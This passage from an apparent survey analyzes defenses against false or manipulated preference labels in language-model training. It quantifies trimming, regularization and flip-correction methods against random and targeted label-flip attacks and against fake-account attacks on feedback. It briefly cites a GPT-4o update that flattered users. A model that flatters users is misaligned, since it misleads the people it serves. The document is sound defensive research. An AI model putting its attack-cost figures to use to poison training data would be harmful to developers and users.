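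If each person answers ten questions and there are no errors, one honest person in 1,024 is enough. With a 30% error rate, about one in 29 must be honest, and with 40%, about one in six. The number of trusted answers needed doesn't grow with the number of questions in the data set. With ten answers per person and a tenth of the results wrong, a slow method needs a few hundred trusted answers, ignoring constants. The problem is the amount of untrusted data, because the proof needs about n^r people for n questions, where r is the number of answers per person. For 1,000 questions, that is a million people if each answers two questions and 10³⁰ if each answers ten.

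The "honest" group can be any group the developer wants to learn about. Meister and Valiant give the example of market research that didn't record which customers were students. A company could hire a few students to rate some of the products, then use their ratings to find the students' preferences in the old data, even if everyone else was trying to hide them. Trusted answers can recover a minority view that a spam filter would delete. The choice of trusted people therefore also determines whose values the learner adopts.

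*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) calculates how much checking a developer has to do when only a share α of the workers rating items is reliable. The goal is to select a share β of the items whose average quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most ε below that of the best possible selection. The algorithm fills in missing ratings by assuming that reliable workers roughly agree on the ranking, then uses the developer's own ratings to decide which workers to follow. Each worker has to rate about 1/(βα³ε⁴) items and the developer about log(1/(αβε))/(βε²). Neither number grows with the number of workers if the number of items grows in proportion.

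The table gives the figures for β = 0.5 and ε = 0.2, ignoring constants.

| Reliable workers | Ratings per worker | Developer's own ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10,000 | 150 |
| 25% | 80,000 | 180 |
| 5% | 10,000,000 | 260 |

The developer has to rate only a few items, close to the theoretical minimum. Each worker has to rate so many that only enormous collections contain enough items for the guarantee to apply. Steinhardt and colleagues think the number per worker could probably be lower.

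### Fake accounts

Most of these remedies depend on the share of bad labelers, and one person can raise that share by opening more accounts. Limits on each voter's influence have the same weakness, because they apply to accounts rather than people.

Suppose 1,000 honest labelers give 100 answers each, and 60% of the answers favor A. If the learner pools the answers without tracking who gave them, an attacker needs 20,000 false answers to erase A's lead. If the learner instead follows the median labeler and counts only accounts with 100 answers, the attacker needs about 960 accounts and 96,000 answers. That is almost five times as many answers, plus whatever the accounts cost. This defense is strong if the platform verifies identities, but weak if a program can open accounts and submit answers.

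Trusted answers are more robust to fake accounts. If an attacker adds 19,000 fake accounts to 1,000 honest ones, the honest share falls to 5%. In the table, the developer's own ratings rise only to 260, from 150 when half the workers are reliable. But each honest worker would have to rate 1,000 times as many items for the guarantee to hold, so cheap accounts can still defeat the method in practice.

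Requiring 100 answers before an account counts discards useful answers even when nobody is cheating. A contractor's staff can easily meet the requirement, but most people who occasionally click a thumbs-up button can't, so the learner learns nothing from them.

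## Costs measured on real preference data

When a developer doesn't know who made each comparison, a defense against manipulation can use only the comparisons themselves. Researchers have tested such defenses on comparisons from Reddit users, paid annotators and, in the widely used UltraFeedback data set, AI raters.

Most of these experiments use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO computes an answer's reward from the language model itself, as a constant, β, times the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's current probability and its probability before training. It puts these rewards into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the model to fit the recorded choices.

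### Two sources of error

In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Chenye Yang, Weiyu Xu and Lifeng Lai compare a defended model with the model ordinary DPO would learn from clean data. They split the error into the bias that the defense causes even when no labels have been flipped and the effect of the flipped labels that get past it.

Their defense relies on the fact that flipping a label changes a pair's pull on the model by an amount that doesn't depend on the model's current predictions. In a Bradley-Terry fit, an honest label pulls the model toward the chosen answer with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave that choice. A flipped label pulls it the other way with a strength of p. The total change is (1 − p) + p = 1, multiplied by β and by the distance between the two answers' features. If rewards are a weighted sum of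 fixed features, the developer can therefore calculate each pair's impact, meaning how much damage a flip could do, before training starts and without knowing which labels are false.

Trimming removes the K pairs with the highest impact, where K is the largest number of flips the developer expects. Soft trimming keeps these pairs but gives them less weight, from about 0.09 for the highest-impact pair to almost 1 at the cut-off in the main experiment. With N pairs in total, flips that survive trimming can shift the average pull by at most

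K·δ / (N − K)

where δ is the highest impact among the remaining pairs. Trimming helps only if some pairs have a much higher impact than the rest. If all pairs had the same impact, an attacker could do just as well by flipping the ones the developer keeps, and there would be fewer honest pairs to outweigh them.

The main experiment used 160,000 comparisons derived from Reddit. A fixed text encoder turned each question and answer into 384 numbers, and the learner fitted one weight per number. The attacks flipped 48,000 labels, or 30%, which Yang and colleagues call a severe stress test rather than an estimate of real attacks. In 22% of the pairs, both answers had identical features, so flipping those labels would have had no effect. An attack on the highest-impact pairs therefore flips about 38% of the labels that can affect the learner.

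The error measure is a model's Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the clean model, averaged over 5,000 questions with 100 candidate answers each. It is zero if the two models choose answers with the same probabilities. A divergence of 0.155 means that the model's probabilities for the answers the clean model would choose are about 14% lower than the clean model's, on a geometric average.

| Method | Clean data, defense set for 30% flips | Random flips | Flips of the highest-impact pairs | Targeted attack |
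|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trimming | 0.018 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft trimming | 0.007 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Regularization | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trimming and regularization | 0.080 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Correction for random flips | not reported | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |

Regularization here penalizes the squared distance between the model's weights and their starting values. The 0.080 in the first column matches the one in the third because trimming removes every flipped pair in that attack, leaving the same training data as it does on a clean data set.

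### When the defenses are worth their cost

When the attacker flipped the highest-impact pairs, trimming reduced the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018, and soft trimming reduced it to 0.064. This attack is the best possible case for trimming, because the attacker flips exactly the pairs that the developer removes. The remaining 0.018 is entirely the bias that trimming causes even without an attack.

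These figures imply that, if this attack is the only threat, soft trimming lowers the average divergence once the probability of an attack exceeds about 7%, and full trimming lowers it more than soft trimming does above about 19%.

The targeted attack steers the model toward a model the attacker has chosen. Only 42% of the flipped pairs were among those with the highest impact, so trimming removed about 20,000 false labels and 28,000 honest ones. Trimming left the model further from the clean model than it would have been with no defense.

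Regularization provided most of the protection against this attack. It reduced the divergence from 0.289 to 0.130, and adding trimming or soft trimming reduced it by a further 9.3% or 4.9%. But regularization also holds the model back when the labels are honest, raising the divergence by 0.069. By the same calculation as before, it lowers the average divergence only if the probability of a targeted attack is above about 30%. Two older methods designed for changes in the data after training did slightly better against this attack, reducing the divergence to 0.103 and 0.107, but they raised it even more on clean data, by 0.096 and 0.089.

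The correction for random flips was the best method against random flips and the worst against the targeted attack. A method that gives less weight to badly fitting labels was almost as bad against the targeted attack, at 1.066. If L is the usual loss for the recorded pick and L′ is the loss for the opposite pick, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the corrected loss as

((1 − ε)·L − ε·L′) / (1 − 2ε)

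The correction adds ε/(1 − 2ε), or 0.75 when ε is 30%, to the pull of every recorded label. Random flips weaken the preferences, and the extra pull makes up for this on average. In a targeted attack, however, the false labels reinforce one another, and the correction strengthens them too.

The high-impact pairs, which an attacker would most like to flip, are also the most useful for learning from clean data. With regularization in both cases, removing the 48,000 highest-impact pairs from clean data added about 0.011 to the divergence. Removing 48,000 pairs at random from those whose answers had different features added only about 0.003.

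The costs were higher for a small neural network with eight hidden units. Trimming 30% of clean data gave a divergence of 0.049, and soft trimming gave 0.013. Under a targeted attack, regularization reduced the divergence from 0.213 to 0.141, and trimming reduced it further to 0.115. In a neural network, the impact of a flip changes during training, so the developer has to recalculate it. Doing this every 500 steps lowered the divergence from 0.115 to 0.106.

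### Small attacks and wrong guesses

At lower attack rates, the defense can do more harm than the attack. Yang and colleagues repeated the targeted attack at four sizes on 6,000 comparisons from each of three data sets. These divergences cover only two candidate answers per question, so they can't be compared with the earlier ones. Each cell gives the divergence without a defense, then with trimming and regularization.

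| Labels flipped | Reddit data | Paid annotators (HH-RLHF) | AI raters (UltraFeedback) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.015 / 0.030 | 0.015 / 0.039 | 0.010 / 0.024 |
| 10% | 0.035 / 0.034 | 0.034 / 0.048 | 0.024 / 0.027 |
| 20% | 0.076 / 0.038 | 0.083 / 0.066 | 0.049 / 0.029 |
| 30% | 0.110 / 0.039 | 0.120 / 0.071 | 0.071 / 0.030 |

With 5% of labels flipped, the defense at least doubles the divergence. It stops increasing the divergence when about 10% are flipped on the Reddit data, and somewhere between 10 and 20% on the other two datasets. Nearly all of the defense's effect comes from regularization, since adding trimming changes the figures by at most 0.004. The experiments all used the same regularization strength, and a weaker penalty might increase the divergence less when attacks are small.

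In another test, the true attack size was always 20% and the developer's guess varied from zero to 32%. For trimming without regularization, the best guess was zero in eight of nine runs, which means no trimming. With regularization, the best guess was usually 32%. The best guess therefore didn't indicate the true size of the attack, and the researchers could find it only because they had a clean model for comparison.

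A wrong guess about the flip rate also biases the correction for random flips. If a developer corrects for 10% flips when there are none, the learner will estimate a true 80% preference as 87.5%, and more honest feedback won't fix this. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, compared methods in a simulation with no flipped labels. The relative error in the estimated weights was 0.162 for an ordinary fit, and 0.311 and 0.445 for two methods that assume some labels are flipped. It was 0.178 for their own method, which estimates a separate reliability for each comparison. If errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, their method needs about 20% more data than the ordinary fit to reach the same error.

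### Treating false labels as rare outliers

*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier method that also evaluates each comparison separately. The learner can add a correction to the reward difference in any comparison, with a penalty of λ per unit. Most corrections are zero, but when a pick contradicts the fitted rewards strongly enough, adding a correction increases the training loss less than changing the rewards to fit the pick would.

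The method effectively limits each pick's influence on the rewards to λ. Capping the influence of surprising picks makes a learner overconfident when the feedback is honest, so the method is biased even on clean data.

Bukharin and colleagues prove that the squared error is at most proportional to (s + m)/n, where s is the number of false labels, m is the number of rewards to estimate and n is the number of comparisons. False labels therefore do little harm if there are fewer of them than rewards. If they are a constant share of the data, s/n doesn't shrink as comparisons are added, so the bound doesn't approach zero. The theorem also sets λ so high that a correction always adds more to the penalty than it takes off the loss. The method then gives the same result as an ordinary fit, so the theorem doesn't show that the method is more robust.

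The experiments used lower penalties. In simulated robot tasks, the method did better than ordinary reward learning in nearly every comparison. The exception was a test with only 6.25% of labels flipped, where it reached 90% of the return possible with true rewards, compared with 94% for the ordinary method. Bukharin and colleagues also trained Llama-2 7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, on published human comparisons without flipping any labels. An AI judge preferred the robust model's answers to the starting model's 64.1% of the time in dialogue and 62.1% in summarization, compared with 59.9% and 57.7% for ordinary direct preference optimization (DPO).

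With 800 test questions per task, either gain alone could be due to chance, but both results are in the same direction. Robust training may therefore improve a model even when nobody has attacked the data, because published data contain ordinary mistakes. In theory, robust training on unattacked data always loses efficiency, but the theory assumes that the labels in such data are correct.

### Tests on newer language models

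In *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, Kim and colleagues (2025) train a model for the worst preference within a chosen distance of the recorded one. At their most cautious setting, a preference recorded as 50% could be anywhere from 34% to 66%. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates the chance that each label was flipped, using features such as the lengths of the answers. *PLC-DPO* (2026) treats each label as possibly correct, reversed or a tie, and combines the training signals for the three cases accordingly.

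The table gives win rates when nobody added false labels. The opponents differ between rows, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Test | Ordinary DPO | Robust methods, worst to best |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, Phi-3-mini on UltraFeedback | 43.8% | 40.3 to 44.9% |
| *When Human Preferences Flip*, Pythia-1B on UltraFeedback | 67.0% | 65.6 to 66.9% |
| *When Human Preferences Flip*, Pythia-1B on HH-Golden | 87.0% | 70.5 to 88.7% |
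| *PLC-DPO*, Qwen2.5-7B on Nectar | 50% | 26.0 to 50.0% |
| *PLC-DPO*, Qwen2.5-7B on ORPO-mix | 50% | 48.0 to 50.9% |
| Luo and colleagues, Qwen2.5-1.5B on UltraFeedback | 50% | 52.8 to 53.8% |

The two largest losses, 16.5 and 24 points, come from ROPO, a method that gives suspicious comparisons less weight or discards them. But ROPO averaged 59.6% against ordinary DPO on UltraFeedback across three models, so a developer who tested it only there would not have seen the loss on Nectar.

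In Kim and colleagues' experiment, more cautious settings of their method had lower win rates on clean data. All three settings still trailed ordinary DPO when 30% of labels were flipped, and led by one to two points only at 60%, when most labels were wrong. The 44.9% in the table came from Dr. DPO, an older robust method that also did better than ordinary DPO at 30% flips but worse at 60%. However, when a reward model scored the answers instead of a judge, two of the three settings did better than ordinary DPO on clean data.

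Other methods did much better with random flips. Luo and colleagues compared models trained on flipped labels with a model trained with ordinary DPO on clean labels. When 30% of labels were flipped, ordinary DPO's win rate fell to 34.5%, while their own method reached 55.1% and PLC-DPO reached 54.0%.

PLC-DPO's corrections fell on flipped pairs no more often than chance, yet it did about as well as the method of Luo and colleagues, whose corrections were about twice as accurate as chance. The methods' wins therefore don't show that they found the false labels. The gain probably comes partly from something else, such as making the model less confident about every comparison.

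*When Human Preferences Flip* includes tests on larger models, with label flips that depend on the answers. With 40% of labels flipped, its method raised the win rate of Llama-3.1-8B from 56.1% to 68.5%, and that of Mistral-7B from 35.4% to 59.0%. The researchers generated the flips with the same type of formula that the method fits, which favors the method. The benefit is less clear when developers train a separate reward model. In *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026), when the researchers added no flips, a corrected reward model for a 3-billion-parameter language model lowered the win rate by 0.1 points in dialogue and 2.1 in summarization. At 40% flips, it raised the win rate by 2.7 points in dialogue and lowered it by 0.5 in summarization.

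None of these language-model tests included an attacker with a goal. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the method that did best against random flips did worst against a targeted attack, so good results with random flips are weak evidence of protection against manipulation.

### How much feedback is false on purpose

The value of a defense depends on how common attacks are, but the available figures mostly don't measure that. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives a range of 5 to 20% flipped labels, which includes honest mistakes. Bukharin and colleagues flagged 1.2% of the labels in their dialogue data and 10.8% in their summarization data as outliers, but these shares depend on the penalty λ, and a sincere person with unusual tastes can also produce outliers. In two annotation data sets, 15% and 19% of the annotators were known spammers, but as far as anyone knows, they were trying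 to save effort, not to steer a model.

Disagreement can't settle the question either. The online participants who often failed to notice swapped answers agreed with the existing labels only 56% of the time. Two honest people would agree that often if each picked the more popular answer about two times in three. So would two people with identical firm preferences who each gave the wrong answer a third of the time. Near-ties add to the disagreement. *When Human Preferences Flip* removed the 31% of UltraFeedback pairs whose scores were almost equal before adding flips.

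The simulated attack on Chatbot Arena's public votes found that an attacker needs false votes equal to less than 0.1% of the total, but it didn't measure how many false votes people actually cast. The GPT-4o update that flattered users is a documented failure of learning from feedback, but it didn't require anyone to lie.

The experiments of Yang and colleagues suggest that when deliberate attacks affect less than 5% of labels, regularizing as strongly as they did will do more harm than the attack would have. But KL divergence may exaggerate that harm. It counts any departure from the clean model as an error, including changes that improve answers, and in several of the tests above judges preferred robustly trained models to the clean one.

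The average divergence can also hide serious damage. Suppose an attack leaves 99% of answers unchanged and raises the divergence to 1 on the remaining 1%, all of them about the same medicine. The average rises by 0.01, which is less than the 0.018 that trimming added on clean data. A developer who looked only at the average would conclude that accepting the attack is better than trimming, even though the model's answers about that medicine have changed greatly.
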